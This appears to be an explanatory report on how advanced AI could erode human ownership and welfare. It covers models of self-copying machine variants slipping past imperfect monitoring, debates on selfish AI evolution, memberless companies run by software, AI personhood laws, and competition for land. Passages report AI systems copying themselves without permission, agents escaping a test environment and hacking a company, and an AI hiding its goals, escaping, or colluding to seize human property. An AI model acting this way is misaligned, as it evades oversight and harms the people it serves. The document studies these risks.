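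When people can't tell machines apart at all, every machine must sell for the same price. The variant then gets as much electricity as the others and spreads. The only stable outcome is the worst one, in which every machine uses all its output to make copies of itself, so nobody can gain a further advantage.

### Why small deviations escape the price signal

In the intermediate case, buyers can measure only imperfectly how many copies a machine has made. Ely and Szentes prove that, surprisingly, the only stable outcome is still the one with no consumer goods, however precise the measurement is.

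Suppose measurements can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and small errors are more common than large ones. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading falls between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers pay full price for any machine with a reading in that range. They can be sure something is wrong only when a reading is above 1.1. A variant that makes 1.01 copies gets a reading above 1.1 only if the error is above 0.09, which is rare.

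Even if people destroy all of a variant's copies whenever its reading gives it away, its numbers change in each generation by a factor of

h × G(1 + a − h)

where h is the number of copies it makes, a is the largest possible error and G gives the probability that the error is below a certain size. If the probability of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1, the results are:

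| Extra copies made | Chance of detection | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Halving the number of extra copies halves the variant's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. If the number of extra copies is small enough, the advantage is therefore larger than the risk. More precise measurement lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it.

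The proof requires that errors become gradually rarer as they approach the maximum size. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, owners would detect the variant with 1% extra copies 5% of the time, and it would shrink by about 4% per generation. Most real measurement errors probably become rarer as they get larger, so the assumption is reasonable, but the claim that any imperfection leads to disaster depends on it.

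### How long the takeover would take

The theorem establishes which outcome is stable, but not how soon the economy would reach it. Suppose a variant starts as one machine in a million and nobody detects it. If it makes 1% more copies per generation than the original, it becomes as numerous as the original after ln(999,999)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390, generations. If it makes 10% more, this takes about 145 generations.

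If each generation lasts as long as a machine, about three years, 1,390 generations take over 4,000 years, but they take less than four years if software copies itself daily.

Measurement slows the spread. With the errors in the table, the variant with 1% extra copies needs about 2,800 generations to take over instead of 1,390. If the largest error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fastest-growing variant makes only 0.01% extra copies and needs about 276,000 generations. In this example, making the measurement ten times as precise makes the takeover take about a hundred times as long. Imperfect monitoring can't protect people forever, but it might protect them for as long as they care about.

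### What people could do besides lowering the price

Ely and Szentes assume that each machine installs its own software, errors included, on every machine it makes, and that people can't change it. But buyers might erase a new machine and install a version they trust. They wouldn't have to do this every time. In the example, every variant would shrink if buyers reinstalled the software on a random 1% of machines in each generation and destroyed the copies of machines with suspicious readings. Both measures are needed because the reinstalling deals with small deviations and the readings with large ones. This requires a clean master copy and an installer that people can trust. If AI systems did the installing, people would have the same problem with those systems.

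Buyers in the model also learn very little from experience. They treat a reading of 1.09 as no more suspicious than a reading of 1, because they believe all machines on the market are ordinary. Buyers who knew about variants could average the readings of machines running the same software. Across 1,000 copies, the average would have a typical error of about 0.001, so an extra 1% would be obvious. But they would need to know which machines are related. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents will need a system of identities and records, and they cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived participants can tamper with their records.

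Scrapping surplus machines would help less. If people scrapped the extra 1% at random in each generation, the first variant would reduce consumption only from 100 to 99. But random scrapping doesn't favour the original, so a variant that made 2% extra copies could replace the one that made 1%, and one that made 3% could then replace that. Ely and Szentes note that their results are much the same if people can get rid of machines for free.

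Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* reports three changes that the economist Tyler Cowen suggested making to the model. The first is to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale. If costs rose with scale, it would be harder for machines to keep reproducing. That could limit their total number, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the original machines. A variant can replace them even if the total doesn't grow, as long as rising costs affect both kinds equally.

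Cowen's second suggestion is a richer set of contracts between people and machines. If the machines don't mind risk, he thinks an optimal contract should be available. In the claims firm, for example, the owner could ask the branch manager for a fixed $500,000 a year and let him keep whatever else the branch makes. The manager would gain $100,000 in simple years and lose $100,000 in difficult ones. The owner would get her full $500,000 without knowing anything about the costs.

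But this solution makes the manager the residual claimant. If the manager is software, it needs its own money to get through difficult years. Unless several AI systems compete for the branch, it also keeps any growth in profits beyond the fixed payment, as AI-run businesses would if people lent them money at a fixed rate. The contract also works only if the software responds to payment, and in Ely and Szentes's model a machine makes the same number of copies whatever anyone offers it.

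Finally, Cowen suggests considering variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people, for instance by taking electricity from a different kind of machine. Consumers might then lose less, but the people who own those other machines would still lose.

### Whether selection favours selfish machines

The model is part of a wider dispute about whether AI systems will evolve to serve themselves. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they probably will. Natural selection needs only the three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three, because companies will use many different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

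He calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. This requires no conscious intent, so the word can apply to machines that feel nothing. In his example, some companies tell their software never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell it not to get caught. The second kind has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will then copy it or lose business to it. Over time, firms that have had no trouble will also cut back on checks and give software access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

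Hendrycks worries mainly about AI systems that compete with people. Ely and Szentes point out that their model has no such competition, since its machines only help people produce things.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to produce selfishness. Dogs and farm animals meet them too, but people controlled their breeding and could select for docility. Boudry and Friederich argue that people can select AI systems in the same way, even in a ruthless market. They add that AI development also differs from typical natural selection because engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. However, they agree that highly intelligent AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

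In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI, their term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

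Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes the main objection of critics who find the comparison between AI and domestic animals too reassuring. They argue that breeding animals for milk or fur doesn't make them harder to control, whereas people will select AI for its cognitive ability, which reduces the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a drive to escape, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while a program that runs a company can also hide money.

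Another objection is that many people now select AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model released for download, and some users will prefer software that evades filters or attacks computers. Boudry compares this to the many farmers who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He thinks the harm would then come from human intentions rather than blind evolution. This distinction affects the remedy, because the law can punish people for choosing harmful software but can't punish software that spreads by itself.

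*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even human breeders could fail, because they can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic faults. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that this behaviour didn't come from evolution, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

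In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that animal breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing anything about genes. He argues that a language model has no interests that deception could serve, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. A commenter on his article disagreed that such software was safely under control, pointing out that agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is evidence that owners can temporarily lose control of software, but not of natural selection, which would require many generations of software competing to reproduce.

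Ely and Szentes's model weakens the reassurance that domestication offers. The people in it act as breeders, giving electricity to the machines that are profitable. They still lose, because they have left the copying to the machines and can't see small deviations, whereas a dog breeder can usually tell which puppies bite. Boudry says that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception makes a model less likely to survive. But companies can retrain a model only for deception they notice, and Hendrycks warns that software that merely appears useful may spread as well as software that is useful.

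For now, people still decide which AI models to train and which to withdraw, so the conditions of the theorem don't hold. They would come closer to holding if AI systems trained and installed their successors and people checked only the results. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has moved from the breeder's control towards an ecosystem of its own. An owner could usefully track what share of new copies a person approved and how often someone replaced the running software with a version they had checked.

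## The law and political power behind property

To own something is to have a claim that others will enforce. A deed to a house is worth something because the police will remove a stranger who moves in. An owner who wants to replace faulty software also depends on other people. If she tells a data centre to switch it off, either the staff must accept her authority to give that order or a court must make them comply.

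Human owners could lose their position even if they invested as well as any machine, because the law might let AI systems own property too, or the people and institutions that enforce human claims might stop enforcing them.

### Owning things without feeling anything

Companies are legal persons, although they feel nothing. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a report on state laws about AI, points out that corporations can own property, sign contracts and be liable for harm, but can't vote. The law professor Shawn Bayern explains in *Autonomous Organizations* that legal persons need not all have the same rights and powers.

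The law lets companies own property, sign contracts and be sued largely because it is convenient. If 500 investors build a bridge through a company, a steel supplier can sign one contract with the company instead of 500 with the investors, and can sue the company if it doesn't pay. The company keeps the bridge when investors sell their shares or die. None of this depends on whether the company has experiences, so a lack of experiences can't be what keeps AI from owning property.

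No AI system is a legal person in the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood, and four of those states now have such a law.

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny legal personhood to AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that the law's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but it does not change the status of existing companies. In 2023, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excluded AI from the legal definition of a person but kept organisations in it.

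A 2024 Utah law forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The law's full list of things they may not recognise, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), also includes weather and astronomical objects. An animal rights group has challenged the law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

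These laws change little for now, because AI systems did not already have such rights. AI Frontiers expects the laws mainly to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, as they might otherwise have done.

### A company that belongs to nobody

Bayern argues that software can already get most of what a legal person has by taking charge of a company. He set out the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), after Bitcoin had made it easier for software to hold money without a bank. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American kind of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. The route goes like this:

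1. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program indicates.
3. She gives the company some money and the program.
4. She resigns.

The company now has no members, and only the software controls it, under the terms of the agreement. These might provide, for example, that the company accepts an offer whenever the program prints "yes". Bayern argues in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's states in this way. The software can then own property, make contracts and sue through the company. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), he calls this basic legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate". The procedure works however simple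 the program is, and whether or not it feels anything.

*How to Count AIs* defends "A-corps", which have human owners. A company without members, however, has no owners, so its profits belong to no human, and the software running it can reinvest them indefinitely.

Some lawyers doubt that this would survive a court case. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answers critics who expect judges to block it because it departs too far from legal experience, because judges fear robots, or because law exists to serve people. He rejects all three as predictions of what courts would do. A more practical difficulty is that many states dissolve an LLC after some months without members. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says that founders facing attempts to stop them have many ways to reach the same result and many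 jurisdictions to choose from, though he grants that everything in law is subject to dispute. A company from a permissive state would still need banks and customers elsewhere willing to deal with it.

The four state laws may not block this route, because the company, not the software, is the legal person. AI Frontiers notes that the laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation.

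### Ohio House Bill 469

A bill in Ohio does address it. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 on 23 September 2025, and it goes much further than the laws in force. According to Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, it would:

- declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law
- deny them any form of legal personhood, including marriage
- void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company
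- deny that AI systems can own, control or hold title to property, including financial accounts.

Under the bill, anything an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. Three different companies could fill those roles, and the bill has no rule for deciding which would have the better claim.

The bill may also leave a gap, because its definition of a "person" includes any entity that Ohio recognises as a legal person. The founder of a memberless LLC could therefore argue that the company itself is the person responsible for the software and can keep its assets. A judge could answer that the software is acting as a manager, which the bill forbids.

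Even if the bill withholds legal recognition from a program, the program will still have the password to any account it alone controls. A court can't do anything about the program until someone finds it. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted on outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation that year.

The bill is not law. The Ohio House of Representatives' status page, *House Bill 469*, showed it still in the House Technology and Innovation Committee. Claggett, who chairs the committee, said in November 2026 that none of its eight AI bills, including one to prevent AI marriage, was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Lawmakers have until mid-December to pass anything.

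### Whether sentience is the right test

Sponsors of these bills mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Claggett told News From The States that courts must hold the human wrongdoer responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the sponsor of a similar bill gave the example of a firm that blames a self-driving car for a crash. The Oklahoma House passed that bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but in September AI Frontiers did not count Oklahoma among the states with a ban.

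If the aim is to protect human ownership, sentience is a poor test. A ban on owning property that applied only to AI without feelings would let a sentient system buy all the land it could afford, leaving no more for humans than if a non-sentient system had bought it. A ban based on the claim that AI can't feel would also look weaker if the evidence changed, even if the threat to human owners stayed the same. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

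Ohio's bill would ban every AI system from owning property, so the ban would work just as well without the bill's sentence about sentience.

It would make more sense to ask who receives the money and who can replace the software. Suppose the same program runs three organisations:

| Organisation | Who benefits from its income | Who can replace the program |
|---|---|---|
| A shop with human shareholders | The shareholders | The shareholders |
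| A charity that must buy mosquito nets | People at risk of malaria | The trustees |
| An LLC with no members | No person, if the program reinvests everything | Nobody in the company |

Of these arrangements, only a company with no human beneficiary takes wealth out of human hands. A law banning such companies would address this directly, without needing a theory of consciousness, though it would also have to cover companies whose human beneficiaries are beneficiaries in name only.

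Sentience affects what people owe an AI system. If an AI system could suffer, a ban on its owning property might deprive it of the means to protect itself, and people would have to weigh that against their own interests. An article in AI Frontiers therefore argues that lawmakers should avoid broad bans for now, and suggests narrower ones, such as keeping AI systems out of the stock market. An article in The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

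### The case for letting AI own property

The law and philosophy scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving advanced AI property and contract rights could make people safer. Their argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. An AI agent with its own goals needs money and compute to pursue them, so the threat of losing those things gives it a reason to obey the law.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) builds on their work. Barnett expects AI agents with goals that people don't share to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. If such an agent owns nothing and people can alter it or shut it down at will, its best chance is to hide its goals and try to escape. If it can earn and keep money, it can pursue its goals openly. In his example, an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible could steal them and risk deactivation,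 or get a job and buy them.

Owning property could give an AI a reason not to steal, because it would have more to lose if caught. Suppose an AI can do honest work worth $10 million and also has a chance to steal $5 million. If it steals, there is a 40% chance that it is caught and loses everything. If it can't own property, the work earns it nothing, while theft brings in $3 million on average (60% of $5 million). If it can own property, it makes $10 million by staying honest and an average of $9 million by stealing (60% of the combined $15 million), so it stays honest.

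In general, an AI that cares only about its average wealth will pass up a theft if

S < H × p/(1 − p)

where S is the amount it could steal, H is what it stands to lose and p is the chance that someone catches it. For an AI with $10 million to lose, the limits are:

| Chance that someone catches it | Largest theft it would pass up |
|---|---|
| 40% | $6.7 million |
| 10% | $1.1 million |
| 1% | $0.1 million |

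Barnett adds that people would lose little by granting AI systems property rights if the systems turned out to share human goals, because the systems could give their income to people. He wants to keep other controls on AI and to choose the rights carefully.

### The case against

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that people could also end burglary by handing their money to the burglars. Wherever the law sets its limits, an AI that would gain by breaking them will look for a way to do so. Being allowed to own property lets an AI make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it also got away with starting a pandemic, since it can't fall ill. In his example, an AI could expect to double its wealth if the humans it has to deal with died, and by the formula above it would go ahead despite a 40% chance of getting caught.

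Barnett replies that people also want different things and mostly trade instead of fighting. He cites research that attributes war to failed bargaining rather than to conflicting values alone. Byrnes thinks Barnett overlooks how much people want to fit in with those around them. Few of us seriously plan crimes even when we could probably get away with them, and an AI might not share that reluctance. The table supports his worry in one respect, because the deterrent almost disappears when detection is rare, and more capable AI systems would presumably be harder to catch.

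The deterrent also has a drawback for human owners, because it works only if AI systems have a lot to lose. An AI with a 40% chance of being caught would need $150 million of its own at stake to be deterred from stealing $100 million. A cap on AI wealth would protect people's share but weaken the deterrent against large crimes.

People would then lose relative wealth in the case the policy is meant for, where AI systems don't share human goals. Systems that share those goals may give their income away, but those that don't will keep and reinvest it, so even a small starting share could compound into most of the world's wealth. People could accept this if it kept the peace and their own wealth still grew. But they might not be able to reverse the decision later, once AI systems had the money to influence the law.

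AI Frontiers accepts that legal rights might help an AI gather wealth at everyone else's expense, but notes that a powerful enough AI might do so without them. It also warns that a company could create large numbers of AI systems with the right to vote. A million copies of an AI citizen could win most local elections for the company that made them. Property rights don't bring that danger, since companies own property and don't vote, but money can still buy political influence.

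### Why governments respect property

Even if the law never lets an AI own anything, people would still depend on governments to enforce their property claims. Governments may have less reason to do so once production no longer requires people.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and the government takes 30 in tax. If a ruler who cared only about revenue seized every business, engineers would leave and investors would stop investing. If output then fell to 25, he would have less than before. But if machines ran and repaired the businesses, and the businesses paid for their own expansion, output would stay at 100 after the seizure and the ruler would get all of it. Something other than revenue would have to restrain him, such as voters, courts that his police obey, or the fear of a revolt.

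Some writers on AI call a broader version of this problem the "intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people mainly because they profit from it. Schools produce workers who earn more and pay more tax, and firms offer good salaries because they would otherwise lose their staff. If AI did the work, spending on schools and salaries would no longer bring a return. People might still want human teachers for their children, but nobody with money would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

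The name comes from the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. Their governments can raise money from these resources instead of from taxpayers, and many neglect their people. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has vast mineral wealth, an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

One suggested sign that the curse has begun is that governments collect more of their revenue from companies that use AI and less from people's wages, as they would if AI replaced workers. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States.

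That would be a sign of dependence on AI, but it wouldn't show that governments had stopped caring for people, because countries with the same kind of income treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

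Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their hold on power. If so, Oman's record is less reassuring for an automated economy than it seems, because a ruler whose police and soldiers are loyal machines has less to fear from a crowd. Norway gives more reason for hope, because it had a working democracy before it found oil, and its voters kept control of the money. Countries would be in a similar position if they settled how to share income from AI while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

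Pensioners are another counterexample, because governments pay them and protect their savings even though most no longer work. But pensioners vote, and younger workers, who hope to reach old age themselves, support them. People in an automated economy would still have votes, as long as elections still decided anything, but no group of workers would support them.

### Losing control without a coup

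Under the intelligence curse, at least a few owners and officials remain in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how even they could lose control without any AI planning a takeover or breaking a law. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't run without them. People can express what they want as customers and voters, but institutions also depend on clerks who may refuse an absurd order and soldiers who may refuse to fire. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, people will still vote and buy things, but institutions will no longer depend on them.

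The losses can also reinforce each other. Suppose AI-run companies earn most of an economy's profits and pay for most of its lobbying. They successfully lobby for a rule that lets them make more decisions without shareholders' consent, and AIs write news stories defending the rule as good for growth, which may be true. Shareholders keep their shares, but the shares entitle them to less.

Kulveit and colleagues are right that people can lose control without anyone planning it, but whether they do depends heavily on who has the better AI and how easily people can organise. People will have AI too. A capable AI adviser could read every bill, tell each shareholder what it would cost her and help her find allies. This wouldn't work if the advisers were unfaithful, or if owners couldn't tell whether they were faithful, which is the same problem that lets managers keep agency rents. Even a faithful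 adviser might recommend doing nothing, because a small shareholder has as little reason to fight a bad rule alone as to investigate a manager's waste. But AI could also make it easy for millions of shareholders to fight the rule together, and then they might win.

### Whether AI systems would need the same law

The economist Robin Hanson offers a different reason to expect human property to last. AI systems would need stable property law as much as people do, because they would lend, trade and make contracts with each other. If a group of them seized everything that belonged to people, every other AI system would have to plan for the risk of being next. Lenders would charge higher interest, and systems that had relied on contracts would spend more on guards. Rules that AI systems kept for their own benefit could then protect human owners, even if no one cared about those owners.

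This protection is strongest when people have little worth taking. If people held 1% of all wealth, AI systems that seized it would become only about 1% richer, which might not be worth any damage to the law. If people held 90%, seizing it would make AI systems ten times as rich, but people would also have far more to defend it with. The most dangerous time could therefore be when people still owned a great deal but had already handed the police and the courts to machines.

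AI systems could also uphold property law among themselves while taking property from humans. Byrnes argues that if they don't care about people, they would all gain from agreeing to wipe out humans and take their property, and that competent systems could presumably reach such an agreement. European settlers in North America similarly enforced contracts and land titles strictly among themselves while taking land from the people already living there, and this did not make the settlers' own titles worthless.

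Whether other AI systems would oppose a seizure of human property depends on how far they expect it to spread. If stronger systems might take from anyone weaker, every weaker AI system has a reason to defend human owners, since its own property could be taken next. But if humans are easy to tell apart from AI systems, the stronger systems can promise to take only from humans, and the weaker ones may believe them. Taking only from humans would be harder if people and AI systems held shares in the same companies and lent each other money, because seizing human assets would then bankrupt some of the AI systems too. However, AI systems would have to be able to own shares, which the state bans rule out.

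## Competition for land, energy and other fixed resources

Even if every government and AI system respected human property, some people could become too poor to survive. Suppose a woman has a secure income of $50,000 a year. She spends $20,000 on food, housing and heating and $30,000 on everything else. AI then makes everything else free, but the AI industry also needs land and energy. It bids up their prices until the same food, housing and heating cost $60,000 a year, which is more than her entire income.

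In the earlier examples, people's share of wealth could fall without making them poor, because their real wealth kept growing. That growth could stop if people and machines compete for a fixed factor, which is an input whose supply nobody can expand, such as land or, in the short run, electricity.

### People and machines on the same land

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a population grows until most of its members can barely survive, because more and more people have to live off the same land. Korinek extends this idea to machines in his model, where people and machines both absorb resources, supply work and multiply. Output is

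Y = T^a × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−a)

Here T is the fixed supply of land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do. The owners of T receive a fraction a of output as rent, and the rest pays for work. The subsistence cost is the output needed to maintain or replace one person or machine. A population grows if its members each receive more than this and shrinks if they receive less.

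Let a be 1/2, T be 1 and both subsistence costs be 1. A person does one unit of work and a machine does four. Without machines, the land supports one person, who produces 1 and consumes 1. Half of her income is wages and half is rent. The units are arbitrary, so one person here could represent a billion.

At that point, extra machines would add output at a rate of 2 each and cost only 1 each to maintain, so people gain by building some. If people own all the land, they add machines until the last one only just covers its upkeep. If machines own some of the land, they spend their rent on more machines. The populations settle at these levels:

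| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Total output | Wage for one person's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, without machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| People, with machines | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Half each | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 | 0.16 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.13 |

When people own all the land, it supports a third more of them than it did without machines. Their work earns only a quarter of what they need to survive, so they live mainly on rent. When they own half the land, the population is slightly smaller than it was without machines, and when they own five-ninths, it is the same. When machines own all the land, a person's work would earn only an eighth of what she needs, so nobody survives, even though total output is higher than in any other row.

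The numbers are only an illustration. Setting a at 1/2 gives landowners half of all income, whereas Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income today at about 5%.

### What happens as machines improve

Korinek then lets machines become ever more productive. He concludes that the value of human work and the number of people both fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

- People keep all the property, so machines get only their upkeep.
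- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that people's goods require. They might run on sunlight collected in space, for example, and leave farmland alone.
- Human labour remains essential for something that machines need.

The third exception would protect only as many people as the machines needed. If chip factories required a million human inspectors, there would be an economic reason to feed them, and perhaps their children, but not all eight billion people.

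The first exception seems stricter than necessary. If people in the example keep half the land and machines become ten times as productive, wages fall to almost nothing, but the number of people rises from 0.93 to 7.6 because rents grow with output. People who hold a fixed share of every resource they need can also stop trading with machines and farm without them. Half the land would support 0.5 people that way, however productive the machines became. People disappear from this economy only if they lose their land, for instance by gradually selling it to machines that are more patient or can earn more from it.

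### Whether an economy needs human customers

Korinek argues that a lack of human customers would not stop machines from pushing humans out of the economy, and he calls the opposite view a fallacy. In the last row of the table, no people are left, but every unit of output still has a buyer because the four machines produce four units and use all of them to maintain themselves.

In such an economy, a copper mine might sell to a chip factory, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells computing power to the software that runs the mine. Each business has a paying customer. Companies already sell a great deal to other companies, and a chip designer doesn't need its customers to be human.

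The objection is right about particular businesses. The claims firm would close if no one had a home or car to insure. A sudden loss of wages could also cause a recession, because shops would lose customers before other buyers had replaced them. But such a recession would be a problem of adjustment, and it wouldn't show that the buyers have to be people.

Korinek's argument shows only that a machine economy is possible. Such an economy would require two conditions that do not hold today: machines would have to do every job from mining to chip-making, and control the income, since human owners would spend at least some of it on themselves.

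### Whether population adjusts to subsistence

The model assumes that the population grows whenever people have more than they need to survive. That described most of history quite well, but in the past two centuries people in rich countries have become much richer while having fewer children. The table is therefore not a population forecast.

The economic result holds even if the number of people stays at 1 whatever they earn, while machines still multiply. Each person receives 1.25 if people own all the land, 0.94 if they own half and 0.12 if they own none, compared with 1 before the machines arrived. This version includes the people who would have been missing from the first table, but they are poor.

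Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the human population could shrink without starvation, because couples might have fewer children if they can't afford the space and education they want for them. Falling birth rates would be weak evidence of this, though, since birth rates have also fallen in places where people were getting richer.

The more important assumption is that whoever controls the machines' income keeps spending it on more machines. Machines crowd people out only if this holds. An AI system that kept a fortune in a bank account and built nothing wouldn't raise the price of food.

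### When prices would rise

Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to benefit at first, because AI's products get cheaper and most of the scarce things it needs early on, such as silicon, matter little to households. The harm begins when there are enough machines to compete with people for land and energy. Even if wages stayed the same, those who gain from AI might outbid workers for homes near city centres, forcing them to live further out and commute for longer.

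Price changes can therefore affect people and machines very differently. Most of a machine's spending goes to things like computing, which keeps getting cheaper, while much of a person's goes to housing and services that other people provide. According to Darden Ideas to Action, Korinek estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human economy had almost stagnated. These estimates depend on which spending he assigned to machines, since people use computers too.

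### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, who also argues for giving AI systems property rights, bases a forecast on the same mechanism in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are guesses rather than results derived from a model.

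Barnett thinks ordinary equipment might be the scarce input in the short run. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. If AI workers multiply faster than the railways and factories they use, each extra worker adds little output, and human wages fall. He expects better technology to more than offset this effect for many years.

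He doesn't think technology can improve forever. Even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers will mean less land and energy for each.

In an economy of people, starvation puts a floor under wages, because when workers die, labour becomes scarcer and the survivors earn more. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor. If a machine can do a person's work on less energy than her food requires, its owner can profitably offer that work for less than she needs to live on, and her death would not make labour scarce.

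How far wages fall depends on how easily firms can do without land. Suppose landowners receive 5% of income at the start, and the amounts of labour and equipment both grow 1,000-fold on the same land:

| How easily other inputs replace land | Change in wages | Improvement in technology that would restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately (σ = 1) | −29% | 1.4-fold |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | −99.96% | 2,600-fold |

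In the first case, fairly ordinary progress would protect workers. In the second, output can never grow more than 20-fold without better technology, and landowners receive nearly all of it. Barnett's long-run forecast is much more convincing if the world resembles the second case. Taller buildings and indoor farms can substitute for land, which makes the first case more plausible, but they use energy and materials that may also be scarce.

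Restrepo's proof that workers as a group end up no worse off doesn't apply when land is scarce. But low dollar wages alone wouldn't make people poor. If a robot's work costs a few cents an hour, the things robots make should be cheap too. Workers' living standards depend on how much food, housing and energy an hour of their work can buy.

Wages also aren't people's only income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, thanks to investments and other income. Their company builds software to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is consistent with the second row of Korinek's table, where people prosper on rent. But people with no wealth would still need somebody to give them an income.

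### People and horses

The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Once tractors could plough more cheaply, a farm horse's work was worth less than its feed, and farmers stopped breeding replacements. This happened even though horses could still pull a plough as well as ever and the economy was growing quickly.

Horses were like the people in the last row of the table, because they had nothing to live on except their work. If they had owned their pasture, they could have rented it to farmers with tractors and lived better than before. Humanity as a whole isn't in the horses' position, because people own land and can vote for a government that supports them. A person with no property and no public support would be much closer to that position.

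### Trading with machines and making more land

An optimist could reply that new arrivals usually make an economy richer, because more workers mean more ideas, larger markets and more specialisation. Economists generally think that population growth needn't impoverish the people already there.

Korinek's model supports this reply for people who own land. Half the land supports a human population of only 0.5 if people farm it alone, but 0.93 if they trade with machines that own the other half. If the machines then create new land, so that they own three times as much as people do, the human population rises to 1.04. People get none of the new land, but more machines bid for the land people already own, which raises its rent.

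These higher rents hurt the people who pay them. Whoever builds a new machine pays for the land and electricity it uses, but doesn't compensate the tenants whose rent goes up slightly as a result. So trade can make human landowners richer while other people can no longer afford to eat.

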